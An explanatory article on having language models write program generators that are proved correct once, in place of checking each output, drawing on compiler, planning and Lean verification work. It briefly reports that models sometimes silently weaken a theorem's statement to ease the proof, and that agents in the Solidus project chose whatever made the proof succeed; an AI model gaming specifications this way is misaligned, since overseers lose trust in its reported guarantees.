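# Having a language model write a program that is proved correct once, in place of checking each of its outputs

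## Two places to put the proof: each output, or the program that makes the outputs

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to establish that a program does what it should. It is now also applied to large language models, which write a lot of code and get some of it wrong. The proof can cover the model's outputs one by one, so that each answer must pass a check before anyone uses it. Alternatively, the model can write an ordinary program, called the generator, that produces the answers in the model's place, and a single proof can cover everything the generator will ever produce.

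Developers of compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions for a machine, have chosen for decades between checking each output and proving the program correct, and much of the vocabulary comes from their field. Rinard (2026), in *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, calls the two approaches checked computations and verification, and had one coding agent build the same three compiler optimisations both ways. Current models can therefore use either approach, though the two take different amounts of effort.

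### A thousand code fragments

Suppose someone gives a model a thousand fragments of code to simplify. It should turn x + 0 into x and 10 + 15 into 25, and find less obvious savings where it can. Each new fragment must compute the same thing as the original. In *LLM-VeriOpt*, Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a small, three-billion-parameter model for a similar task on the intermediate code of LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. Its output was verifiably correct 90% of the time. At that rate, about a hundred of the thousand answers would be either wrong or correct but unconfirmed by the checking tool. A stronger model would reduce that number but would not show which answers were wrong.

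One would like a theorem about the model itself, to the effect that all its answers are right. Such a theorem needs a specification: a formal statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. For the general behaviour of a trained network nobody has one. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of an image classifier. To prove it correct, one would have to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could do that would probably not need the network. Research on verifying networks has mostly settled for a humbler property, local robustness, which Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, write as

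for all x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⟹ f(x) = f(x′)

In words, the network f gives the same answer for every input x′ within a small distance ε of a given input x. This property suits photographs, where a slight change in brightness should not change the answer from "dog" to "cat". It is little help with code, where x + 1 and x − 1 differ by one character and need different answers.

Simplifying code is a narrow task, and it has a specification, which is that the new fragment behaves like the old one. So one can at least state the theorem that a model always meets this specification. The theorem is false if the model errs even once. If the model never errs, the theorem is true, but a verifier that only feeds in inputs and looks at the answers could not establish it. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that such a verifier needs, in the worst case,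 about as many queries as there are possible inputs. That number grows exponentially with input length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads), there are 10⁵⁰ possible inputs of ten tokens. A verifier that reads the network's weights avoids this bound, but it has to work with billions of numbers set by training, with no account of what each one is for.

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) describe an exception in *Spec2Weights*. They had a language model write the weights of small networks directly from a plain-language specification, without any training. They certified 12 of 15 such networks on every input of a stated domain, one of them after correcting a single constant. For example, the network that tests the check digit of a card number is exact on all 10¹⁶ strings of sixteen digits, and the proof took a tenth of a second because it had to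 consider only 145 internal states. These networks have three properties that a general-purpose language model lacks: an explicit specification, fewer than 200,000 weights, and weights that are mostly simple numbers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that an ordinary program is simpler than a network for a rule that stands alone.

### Checking every answer

Without a theorem about the model, its answers need checking one at a time. *LPO* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this. The tool, also called LPO, takes short instruction sequences from programs that LLVM has already optimised and asks a model for a better version of each. It runs LLVM's own optimiser on the answer to catch syntax errors, drops answers that bring no apparent gain, and passes the rest to Alive2, which compares two pieces of LLVM code. Alive2 can prove the replacement correct or return a counterexample,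 which LPO sends back to the model for a second attempt. In one case the original code forced a number into the range 0 to 255 by testing whether it was negative and separately taking the smaller of the number and 255. The model proposed taking the larger of the number and 0, then the smaller of the result and 255. This saves an instruction, and Alive2 confirmed it was correct. In eleven months of intermittent use, LPO found 62 simplifications that LLVM had missed. LLVM's developers had confirmed 28 of them and fixed another 13.

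Alive2 uses an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides logical formulas about numbers, bit vectors and similar data. Alive2 turns the comparison into a formula that is true exactly when some input exposes a difference between the two fragments. The solver then finds such an input, shows that none exists, or runs out of time.

Let x stand for an input, y for a proposed output, S(x, y) for the specification ("y is acceptable for x") and V for the checker. V runs every time, and the user relies on this statement:

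for all x, y: V(x, y) = accept ⟹ S(x, y)

The formula means that for any input and any proposed output y, if the checker V accepts the pair, then y is acceptable for that input. This holds however y was produced, so the model need not be reliable. The formula also allows V to refuse good outputs, and some refusals are unavoidable. No program can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike, so a checker has to refuse whenever it cannot establish that they do. Many good outputs can be lost this way. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alive2 accepts only 38.2% of the test programs of one system that uses a model to rewrite loops.

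A test suite is also a V, but the formula is usually false for it, because a wrong program can pass every test. Ye and colleagues cite an audit of programs for graphics processors that an optimisation system had accepted because they passed its tests. Of those programs, 39.5% were incorrect.

When Alive2 accepts a simplified fragment, its proof covers every number that the fragment might receive when it runs (for code with loops, only up to a fixed number of repetitions). The proof doesn't cover any other fragment, so each new one needs its own proof.

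### Proving the program that makes the answers

The other option is to have the model write a simplifier instead of simplifying each fragment itself. *Don't Transform the Code, Code the Transforms* (Cummins, Seeker and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on 16 kinds of rewriting for Python code, including removing added zeros and folding constants. When the model rewrote the code itself, its precision (how often the result was exactly the expected one) was 0.60. When it wrote a program to do the rewriting, from ten examples and with up to 50 rounds of correction, the program's precision was 0.95. The programs missed slightly more opportunities, with a recall of 0.99 compared with 1.00. The model was Llama 3.1, which has long since been overtaken, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems.

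Other advantages do not depend on the strength of the model. The programs in that experiment averaged 34 lines, short enough for a person to read, whereas direct rewriting leaves every output to review. *Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs* (Allain, Blot and colleagues, 2026) argues that if a change occurs n times in a project, one can prompt a model for each occurrence, or have it write one rule and apply that rule everywhere at almost no cost. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in compilers, calls a model that rewrites code directly a "translator" and one that writes a program to do the rewriting a "generator", and notes that one can inspect, verify and reuse what a generator has written.

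A precision of 0.95 is still no guarantee, and a mistake in a generator recurs wherever the faulty rule applies. The guarantee comes from a proof. Let G be the generator, which for each input x either delivers an output, written G(x) = OK(y), or declines. The user now relies on this statement:

for all x, y: G(x) = OK(y) ⟹ S(x, y)

In words, for every input, if the generator G produces an output, that output is acceptable. No checker runs afterwards, because the proof already covers every output G can produce.

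A toy case shows how a finite proof can cover infinitely many fragments. Let the fragments be sums of whole numbers and variables, and let S(x, y) mean that x and y have the same value whatever the variables stand for. The generator leaves a lone number or variable as it is. Given a sum, it first simplifies the two parts. If one of them is now 0, it returns the other; if both are numbers, it adds them; otherwise it puts the sum back together. The proof follows the same steps. A lone number or variable keeps its value because the generator doesn't change it. For a sum, we assume that both parts kept their values and check the three possibilities, each of which takes a line of arithmetic. Every fragment, however long, is built from numbers and variables by addition, so the proof covers them all. If the model had extended the generator to division and included a rule that turns x ÷ x into 1,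 the proof would have failed because x ÷ x is undefined when x = 0.

People and models write such proofs in a proof assistant, software such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq) that has one formal language for programs, statements and proofs. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, infers that writing proofs is among the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects any nonsense and the model has to try again. Models have already written proofs well beyond toy cases. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a blog post by one of the developers of the CertiRocq compiler, describes how a coding agent wrote a 7,800-line proof for one of that compiler's translation steps in about four days, with some guidance in plain language.

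### Leroy's distinction

Leroy (2009) set out both formulas in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, which describes CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C that comes with a machine-checked proof. Leroy models a compiler as a function that returns either compiled code or an error, and calls it verified if a formal proof shows that any code it returns preserves the meaning of the source program. This is the second formula, with the compiler as G, the source program as x and the compiled code as y.

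Under the alternative, translation validation, the compiler itself carries no proof. A validator compares source and compiled code after each run, and the user trusts the code only if the validator approves. Leroy stresses that this alone gives a weaker guarantee than a verified compiler, because the validator might itself be wrong. The first formula is, after all, a claim about V that someone has to establish. Once a proof of it exists, an unverified compiler together with the validator offers a guarantee as strong as that of a verified compiler. (Such a verified checker can also make use of a certificate, extra data that the compiler supplies to make the check easier.)

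A compiler that reports an error for every program, "although useless", satisfies Leroy's definition. The definition captures soundness, which means that whatever the generator delivers is correct, but the generator is free to decline. How often it delivers something useful is a separate property called coverage, the share of inputs that it neither declines nor returns unchanged. Leroy leaves coverage to testing.

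The best argument for checking each output is also about coverage. Ye and colleagues object that an optimiser whose steps have all been proved in advance finds only what those steps can express. In their experiments, an agent rewrote each function from scratch and wrote a separate Lean proof that the new version equals the old one. It produced faster versions of 156 out of 189 functions, in one case by replacing an exponential-time search with a different algorithm, a step that a fixed list of simplification rules would be unlikely to include.

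### The generator is itself an output

The model wrote the generator, so the generator can be wrong too. It is itself an output y, and its specification is the second formula, a statement about all inputs. The kernel now serves as V and checks one program and one proof, once. Checking is still needed, but for a single larger statement that is harder to prove instead of a thousand small ones.

Testing a generator is no more reliable than testing its outputs. In *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to add missing simplifications to LLVM, each of which is in effect a small piece of a generator. Some of the patches were wrong in ways that LLVM's test suites seldom expose, such as mishandling undefined behaviour. Others were too narrow. One report showed that shifting the number 4 right by x places and keeping the last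 bit is the same as checking whether x equals 2. The human developer extended this to all powers of two, a second family of constants and both kinds of right shift, while the agent's patch covered only powers of two and one kind of shift. Requiring a proof of correctness would have exposed the wrong patches but not the narrow one, which is correct for the cases it covers.

A proof also depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. It includes the kernel and the specification, and often the tool that converts the proved program into one that runs. For CompCert, that tool translates definitions in the proof assistant into the programming language Caml, and *Towards Trustworthy Automated Program Verifiers* (2024) notes that users of validators produced this way have to trust the same kind of conversion. The specification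 is the weakest point when a model writes the proof. According to the blog post on the CertiRocq proof, models sometimes silently weaken a theorem's statement to make it easier to prove. The kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, so someone has to check that the statement is the intended one.

A system that modifies itself can likewise prove each change before adopting it, or rely on one proof about the process that makes the changes. The second option is attractive when changes are frequent, but only while the process stays fixed. In Rinard's experience, changes to a verified optimisation broke its existing proofs and led to further repairs.

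## Deciding whether one program can do the job

Proving a program correct takes much more work than checking one output, so it is worth finding out early whether a suitable program can exist. Someone must be able to state what counts as a correct output for every input, and one algorithm of manageable size must handle most inputs. The task must come up often and keep the same rules. The program also needs a safe way to decline inputs it cannot handle.

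### Stating correctness for every input

Automated planning meets this condition well. A planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, such as the stops a lift must make to deliver its passengers. Tasks that share their rules form a domain: moving passengers by lift is one, and stacking blocks is another. To avoid trying every sequence, planners use a heuristic, a function h that estimates the remaining cost from each state s. The standard search algorithm A* finds a cheapest plan, where one exists, if the heuristic never overestimates:

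for all reachable states s: h(s) ≤ h\*(s)

Here h\*(s) is the lowest cost of reaching the goal from s. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write a heuristic for each of 13 domains and a Lean proof that this inequality holds in every task of the domain that passes a few simple checks.

Since h\* is hard to compute, the proofs use two conditions on single states and single steps. The heuristic h must be zero at every goal, and no action may lower it by more than the action costs. Along any plan, h then falls by at most the plan's total cost and ends at zero, so it cannot have started above that cost. For the lift, the agent's heuristic was 2W + R + F, where W is the number of passengers waiting, R is the number riding, and F is the number of floors, other than the current one, where the lift still has to pick someone up or drop someone off. A waiting passenger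 must still board and leave, a riding passenger must only leave, and the lift must visit each of those floors. Every action costs 1 and lowers the sum by at most 1, for any number of passengers.

Bug repair fails the condition, because what counts as a repair depends on what the developer meant the program to do. Allain and colleagues had models write rules for rewriting code, based on real code changes that included 427 fixes to Java programs. They had no formal statement of the right result, so they compared each rule's output with the developer's fix and, where the two differed, ran the project's tests. One could still prove something narrower about such a rule, such as that it changes no other function, but not that it repairs the bug.

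A specification can also be too easy to satisfy. A heuristic that always returns zero never overestimates, but it gives the search no guidance. Pereira and colleagues therefore accepted a heuristic only if it also solved at least as many training tasks as Scorpion, a leading planner, and explored fewer states on the tasks that both solved. LeanPlan then solved 348 of 1,170 new tasks, compared with 272 for Scorpion. Some of the new tasks had 57 times as many objects as the largest training task in their domain.

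### Finding one algorithm of manageable size

Cummins and colleagues had Llama 3.1 write programs that rewrote Python code, and these programs did so more precisely than the model did directly (0.95 against 0.60). Their experiment also shows where such programs become hard to write. It used 480 pairs of short Python programs, before and after a change, with 30 pairs for each of 16 transformations. The model could see ten of each 30 pairs, another ten were hidden, and the transformation did not apply in the last ten. The 405-billion-parameter version of the model first described the change in words and then wrote code for it. Whenever the code failed on an example, the model had to explain the failure before trying again.

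Arithmetic rules, such as removing an added zero, took 1.5 attempts on average, while optimisation rules, such as replacing a loop that computes a dot product with a call to the PyTorch library, took 11.8. The finished programs had perfect precision and recall for seven of the 16 transformations. The weakest program, which turned loops containing a condition into Python list comprehensions, had a precision of 0.73, compared with 0.45 for direct rewriting. On these simple tasks, smaller versions of Llama needed more attempts but produced equally good programs. They were worse at rewriting code directly.

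Direct rewriting had slightly better recall, but this means little because Cummins and colleagues counted an opportunity as found whenever the model changed code that should have been changed, even if the change was wrong.

The experiment is evidence that a model can write these programs, but it doesn't show whether they deserve a guarantee, because it tested them without proving anything about them. A rule that turns x + 0 into x can match every expected output and still change what a Python program does, because x + 0 is the number 1 when x is True. One of the 16 transformations changes behaviour on purpose by duplicating loops.

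Allain and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, on a harder set of 2,207 real code changes from six collections. They also tested two smaller models, which did worse on most of the collections. The models wrote rules in Comby, Ast-Grep and GritQL, three small languages for rewriting code. Each rule has a pattern with placeholders and a replacement. Comby matches patterns against the program's text, with some handling of brackets and strings, while Ast-Grep and GritQL match them against its syntax tree.

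Depending on the language and the collection, between 68% and 100% of GPT-5.4's rules were valid and ran. Of its Ast-Grep rules that ran, the share that reproduced the developer's edit was:

| Kind of change | Share reproduced |
|---|---|
| Misused library functions (Python) | 67.5% |
| Single-statement bugs (Java) | 62.5% |
| Function-level bugs (Java) | 49.4% |

Few of the other rules fixed the bug in a different way. At best, 38 of 212 passed the project's tests. Some rules were too specific to match anything else, some matched too much, and others made only part of the change. Allain and colleagues conclude that rules work much better for local edits than for edits spread over several statements, and they recommend splitting large changes into smaller rules that a person reviews.

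The task was difficult partly because the models saw one change at a time. A single before-and-after pair is compatible with many rules, from one that matches only that line to one that matches half the project. A specification at least excludes unsound rules.

For some tasks no manageable algorithm exists. Google numbers many of its records with 32-bit identifiers, which run out at about 2.1 billion, and has been widening them to 64 bits. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that reads the first bit of an identifier by shifting it 31 places to the right. After the change it has to shift by 63, but nothing in that line connects the number 31 with the identifier's size. A program that found all such places would have to trace data through code that thousands of developers had written over many years, each in their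 own style, which Ziftci and colleagues judged practically intractable. They used a code index to find references up to five steps from the identifier, and gave each affected file to a model to edit. Builds, tests and human reviewers then checked the edits. Over twelve months, three developers submitted 595 changes for 39 such migrations, and the model generated 74% of the changes.

Parts of compilers fall in between. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues found few well-designed studies in which a model had written a core compiler component. They attributed this to the specialised knowledge of compiler internals that the task requires. Rinard's agent nevertheless wrote three optimisations.

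### A task that recurs and keeps its rules

In the 24 Game, a player gets four numbers and has to reach 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once. An earlier method called Tree of Thoughts calls a language model up to 60 times per puzzle while searching for a solution. In *Planning with Language Models Through The Lens of Efficiency*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) instead asked a model to write two short functions. One lists the positions reachable in a single step, and the other checks whether a position is a solution. An ordinary search algorithm then uses these functions to solve the puzzle.

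The search is small. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair can give up to six results (one sum, one product, two differences and two quotients), so there are at most 36 first moves. Each first move can be followed by at most 18 second moves, and each second move by at most 6 third moves, so a puzzle has at most 1 + 36 + 648 + 3,888 = 4,573 positions.

Katz and colleagues had the model write the first function five times, which took two exchanges on average. All five versions solved the 1,361 solvable puzzles in a collection of 1,362 and correctly reported that the other one has no solution. Running through the whole collection took between 3.6 and 6.9 seconds. At 60 calls to the model per puzzle, Tree of Thoughts would have needed up to 81,720 calls for the same collection, and it solved at most 75% of a sample of 100. The later conference version, *Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and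 colleagues, 2024), covers four kinds of problem. Its method solved all four completely with a few calls, while the rival methods needed hundreds of thousands.

These functions, too, had only passed tests. The published check for a solution accepts any result within 0.001 of 24, to allow for rounding errors. This is harmless with playing cards, but the rules require only that the numbers be integers. Given 24,025, 1,001, 1 and 1, the program would report a wrong solution, because 24,025 ÷ 1,001 is about 24.000999. An attempt to prove the program correct for all integers would have failed here, and using exact fractions would fix the error.

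Later work reduced the human effort and then added the proof. In *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues used automatic tests in place of the person who corrected the model's code. Producing the code took an average of 2 to 10 calls to the model, depending on the model and the domain. The minimum is two because there are two functions to write. In one trial with Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a grid, the code let the player push a box onto a square that already held another box. The code passed the researchers' tests but solved none of the evaluation tasks correctly. A simple extra check that no two objects share a square would have caught the mistake.

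Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, had a model write heuristics that let a planner move to a better state at every step without getting stuck. A checker looked for states that broke this property and showed the model any it found. The model needed 3.4 candidates per domain on average, whereas the best earlier method always generated 25. The checker covered only the training tasks, but LeanPlan's proofs extend to new ones. LeanPlan's agent worked for about 70 minutes per domain, at a cost of $17.30, and none of the 1,170 test tasks required another call to a model.

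These savings depend on repetition. Allain and colleagues applied GPT-5.4's correct rules to the rest of each collection. In 15 of the 24 combinations of rule-writing method and collection, the median rule matched only one place. A rule saves nothing when the change occurs only once. Moves from one Python library to another were more repetitive, and the median GritQL rule for them matched 12 places. The number of repetitions needed to justify a proof depends on how much work it takes to write and check the proof.

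The rules of the task must also stay the same. LeanPlan compares the actions of each domain it receives with those in the proof and does not use the heuristic if they differ. If the lift gained an express mode that serves two floors in one move, the argument for 2W + R + F would no longer hold, and someone would have to find a new heuristic or a new proof.

### A safe way to decline

An optimiser can safely return code unchanged, and a planner can safely report that it found no plan. LeanPlan also checks the assumptions behind its proofs before it starts, for example that at most one block rests directly on any other. It rejected three of the 1,170 test tasks because they failed these checks. The checks also exposed an error in a published benchmark, where a task listed a tile as free although a robot was standing on it.

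In Google's migration, leaving code unchanged is not safe. The function that shifts by 31 still compiles after the identifier grows to 64 bits, but it gives wrong answers. The system therefore lists the places it cannot classify for developers to inspect. It can then safely leave those places unchanged, but a developer has to spend time on each one.

Some refusals are unavoidable, however good the generator is. For example, no generator can always determine whether a given program ever stops. Suppose a generator G always finishes, answers "stops", "never stops" or "don't know", and is always right when it gives a definite answer. We can then write a program D that runs G on D's own text, loops forever if the answer is "stops", and stops otherwise. Either definite answer about D would be wrong, so G must answer "don't know". We can therefore tell that D stops, although G cannot report it.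 We can add D to G as a special case. The improved generator is still sound and covers more programs, but the same construction produces another program for which it must answer "don't know".

Questions of this kind, which no program can answer correctly in every case, are called undecidable. Whether two programs behave alike is one of them, since a test for that could compare any program with an endless loop and so determine whether the program stops. Sound generators for undecidable questions exist and can always be improved, but none is complete (able to answer every case). A language model combined with a checker is also a program and has the same limit, so undecidability is no reason to prefer checking each output.

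Even when no program can solve every instance of a problem, one program may still solve many of them. Planning, for example, is undecidable in general once a task has as few as three numerical variables without upper limits. In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2025) had language models write heuristics for tasks with such variables and ran each heuristic inside an ordinary search for up to ten minutes. People had written the functions that define the legal moves and the goal, so a poor heuristic could slow the search but could not make it accept a wrong plan. With GPT-4.1's heuristics, the best configuration solved 247 of 360 competition tasks, compared with 34 for a search without any heuristic. It solved all 20 tasks in several domains but only 1 of 20 in another. Knowing that a problem is undecidable is therefore not enough to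 predict how many real inputs a program will solve, and one has to test the program on them to find out.

### What a fixed program gives up

A model that handles inputs one at a time can adapt to the peculiarities of each. In Google's migration, the index might point to the line of a test where an identifier is used, while the number that needs changing is computed two lines earlier. The model could change the earlier line because it received the whole file and could edit any part of it. The optimising agent of Ye and colleagues likewise replaced an exponential-time search with a different algorithm because that function allowed it.

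A fixed program can use only the methods written into it. The three tasks that LeanPlan rejected came from a new domain, Cisterns, and broke an assumption that had held in all 20 training tasks. Scorpion, which does not rely on that assumption, solved one of them. A language model given the same tasks could have looked for an argument that doesn't need it. Pereira and colleagues suggest that more varied training tasks might have led the agent to a more general heuristic, but this helps only with irregularities that someone has thought to include.

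The loss is smaller if the two methods are combined. The proved generator handles the regular inputs and passes the rest to a model, whose answers a checker tests one by one. Every delivered output is then either covered by the generator's proof or approved by the checker, and only the cases that need judgement require expensive model calls. Google's system divides the work in a similar way, though without proofs. Ordinary programs find and sort the places to change, and the model edits them.

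Before starting on a proof, one can work through these steps:

1. Write down what makes an output acceptable for any input. If the best available answer is "what the developer meant", keep checking outputs individually.
2. Have the model write the generator and run it on real inputs that it has not seen. If each new batch calls for new rules, let the model handle the inputs directly.
3. Estimate how often the task will recur before its rules change. For a single use, skip the generator.
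4. Decide what the generator returns when it cannot help, and make sure that this does no harm if nobody notices.
5. Look at the inputs it declines. If they include the ones that matter most, extend the generator before proving it, or send them to a model with a checker.

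## Stating what is to be proved, and what the proof will leave out

Once a suitable generator seems possible, someone has to state the theorem to be proved. Since the kernel checks the proof, people need to read only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and the kernel checks only whether the proof is valid.

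Getting the statement right can take most of the human effort. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Succinct used Claude to check about thirty pages of the company's cryptographic arguments in Lean. Claude wrote the proofs largely on its own, but people reviewed the definitions and theorem statements over dozens of rounds. Some errors were easy to miss. Claude repeatedly mixed up the order of "for every" and "there exists", which can turn "there is a key that opens every lock" into the much weaker "for every lock there is a key that opens it". It also defined attackers who knew less than a real attacker would, so the security theorem was weaker than it seemed. Dalal recommends writing the statements and definitions by hand and using the model only for the proofs.

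### How a true theorem can be useless

A compiler that rejects every program meets Leroy's definition of a verified compiler. The formula for soundness shows why:

for all x, y: G(x) = OK(y) ⟹ S(x, y)

If G declines every input, the formula holds whatever the specification S requires, because G(x) = OK(y) is never true and an implication with a false premise counts as true. The kernel would accept a proof a few lines long.

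A specification that is too weak causes a similar problem, even if the generator always answers. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is not negative, a program that always returns 0 satisfies it, even though the correct result for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

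Vempaty and colleagues tested how often verified code comes with little or no specification. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to rebuild an earlier system in which a model writes code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier checks code against its postconditions, which state what the result must satisfy. It accepted 99.1% of the solutions to HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, but 94.7% of the accepted solutions had no postcondition, so the verifier had confirmed only basic properties such as termination. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification. The example in the system's prompt also has no postcondition, which probably explains much of this result.

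Requiring a postcondition helps, but verified programs can still fail tests. In another system, which Vempaty and colleagues built themselves, every part of a fully verified solution had a postcondition tied to a named specification. Even so, 11.5% of the fully verified solutions to one set of problems failed hidden tests, as did 14.8% of those to another set. Weak specifications are one possible cause, but errors in translating the code or in the tests could also explain some of the failures.

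People who write specifications by hand make similar mistakes. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three coding agents audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems with human-written specifications in Lean. The audit found errors in 80 of the specifications, and CLEVER's authors accepted every finding. More than half of the faulty specifications contained slips in how they expressed an idea in Lean, such as missing brackets. Suppose a specification should require a list to have length n and to have the right element at every position i below n:

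length = n ∧ (i < n → element i is right)

Without the brackets, Lean reads the formula as

(length = n ∧ i < n) → element i is right

A list of the wrong length makes the premise false and so satisfies the whole formula. A program could always return an empty list and still have a valid proof.

A successful proof is therefore weak evidence that the specification is right. In the audit, the agent based on Claude proved programs correct for 34 of the 81 flawed problems (80 with a faulty specification and one with a faulty helper definition). It succeeded on 13 of the 17 problems where the error left out a requirement or made one trivial, compared with 21 of the other 64. Errors that make a specification impossible to satisfy are easier to notice, because the proof fails.

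### The three theorems of the Axon compiler

The Axon compiler has a theorem that rules out a generator that refuses everything. Axon translates a small Fortran-inspired language, with numbers, arrays, loops and conditions, into ARM instructions. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the compiler and all its proofs in Lean over 34 days. Rinard supervised the work but did not read the proved code. Rinard later used the compiler to compare checked and proved optimisations.

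Let G be the compiler, x a source program and y the compiled program. The notation p ⇓ b means that running program p can produce behaviour b. The four behaviours that matter here are halting, stopping because of a division by zero, stopping because an array index is out of bounds, and running forever.

The first theorem, refinement, covers each of these four behaviours b:

for all x, y: G(x) = OK(y) and y ⇓ b ⟹ x ⇓ b

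In words, if the compiled program can behave in one of these ways, so can the source program. For programs that halt, the final values of all the source program's variables and arrays must also agree. Refinement rules out wrong results. If the source program always ends with a total of 12, the compiled program cannot end with 13 or run forever.

Refinement leaves a loophole, because a run might go wrong in a fifth way, for example by jumping to a place where there is no instruction. The second theorem, characterisation, closes it:

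for all x, y, b: G(x) = OK(y) and y ⇓ b ⟹ b is one of the four behaviours

Here b can be any behaviour that a run might have. Together, the two theorems guarantee that if a source program has only one possible behaviour, its compiled version has exactly that behaviour.

A compiler that rejects every program still satisfies both theorems, as Rinard points out. The third theorem, totality, excludes it:

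for all x: W(x) ⟹ there is a y such that G(x) = OK(y)

W(x) means that x is well formed. In Axon, a program is well formed if its types are consistent, it declares no variable twice, it avoids certain reserved names, and it contains no "goto" statements. Readers need to check the definition of W as carefully as the theorem, because if W were false for every program, totality would be true but useless, just as soundness is for a generator that always declines.

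Axon can guarantee totality because optimisation is optional. If a proved checker rejects an optimisation's result, the compiler continues with the previous version. None of the three theorems requires the compiled program to be fast, so all three would still hold if the compiler discarded every optimisation. On Rinard's benchmarks, however, optimised programs ran on average more than five times as fast as unoptimised ones.

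### What Axon's theorems leave out

Axon's theorems relate two mathematical objects, a source program in the form of a tree and a list of machine instructions. A user has a text file and a processor. The following parts of the compiler connect the two, and the proof does not cover them:

| Part of the trusted base | Lines of Lean (approximate) | What an error could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics of the source language | 200 | The theorems describe the wrong language |
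| Semantics of the machine instructions | 500 | The theorems describe a machine that doesn't exist |
| Parser, which reads the source text | 650 | Axon compiles a different program from the one in the file |
| Printer, which writes the assembly text | 580 | The processor runs different instructions from the proved ones |

A semantics is a formal definition of what each construct in a language does. These four parts total about 1,930 lines, compared with about 31,000 lines of theorems and proofs. Rinard looked through the four parts and found them plausible but did not audit them rigorously. The trusted base also includes Lean, the assembler, the linker, the operating system, the processor and a few axioms (statements that Lean accepts without proof) about floating-point arithmetic.

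One of the gaps that Rinard reports shows why a proof cannot reveal errors in its own assumptions. An early version of Axon stored values in x18, one of the ARM processor's registers (small storage places for values). Apple's macOS reserves x18, so programs must not use it. Axon's machine semantics describes the processor, on which x18 is an ordinary register, so a proof could easily have missed the mistake. Rinard discovered it when a test program gave different results in Axon and in a reference version. The coding agent then added a check that stops compiled programs from using x18 and two other reserved registers.

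The other gap concerns fused multiply-add, a single instruction that computes a × b + c. The processor rounds only the final result, while Axon's definitions round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, with a = b = 1.01 and c = −1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. Rounding it first gives 1.02, and the final result is 0. Rounding only at the end gives 0.0001. A program that tests whether the result is zero could therefore take a different path on the real machine than it does under Axon's definitions. The proof does not expose the difference because the semantics of the source language and of the machine both round twice.

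Levine (2026) was sceptical of the paper's claims about testing, and in *Paper*, a newsgroup post, found it "a wee bit aggressive" to claim that AI-written proofs make testing unnecessary. Rinard makes this claim only for the proved code, and later had an agent test the rest. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) describes how the agent generated random sequences of machine instructions and ran each one both in Axon's machine semantics and on a real processor. Of the first 8,200 sequences, 82% exposed a defect, either because the results differed or because the printed text would not assemble. Five repairs to the printer and the semantics removed all the defects found, and the next 4,600 sequences exposed none. Because the sequences were random, not compiled from real programs, the 82% does not measure how often Axon miscompiles a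 program.

One of these defects was in the machine semantics, which compared floating-point numbers by treating their bits as whole numbers. This reverses the order of negative numbers, so the theorems described a machine on which −2 is greater than −1. The agent had to change an axiom and revise 24 lines of proof to fix it.

### Solidus: a theorem that changed during its proof

In Axon the source language was new, so Rinard's agent could define it freely. An established language is harder to specify. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, from July 2026, describes Solidus, a planned compiler in Lean for Solidity. Programmers use Solidity to write smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. In 2023, a compiler error contributed to the theft of more than $50 million from such contracts. Paradigm is an investment firm reporting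 on its own work, and it describes the Solidus code as unaudited and not ready for use.

Solidus is meant to translate Solidity into an intermediate language called Yul, and Yul into bytecode, the instructions of the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM). Only the second half, the backend, exists so far. It comes with a proof that the bytecode gives the same outputs as the Yul program for every input. AI agents, mainly OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6, wrote all of the code, and no person read any of it. The agents worked for about 1,700 hours, at a cost of roughly $150,000 at list prices.

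People still had to decide what to prove. According to Paradigm, the exact theorem became clear only late in the work, because attempts at the proof kept revealing that the specification needed changes. Someone had to judge whether each change was a reasonable adjustment or defeated the purpose of the compiler. Paradigm found that agents left to make these decisions tended to drift from the goal or choose whatever made the proof succeed.

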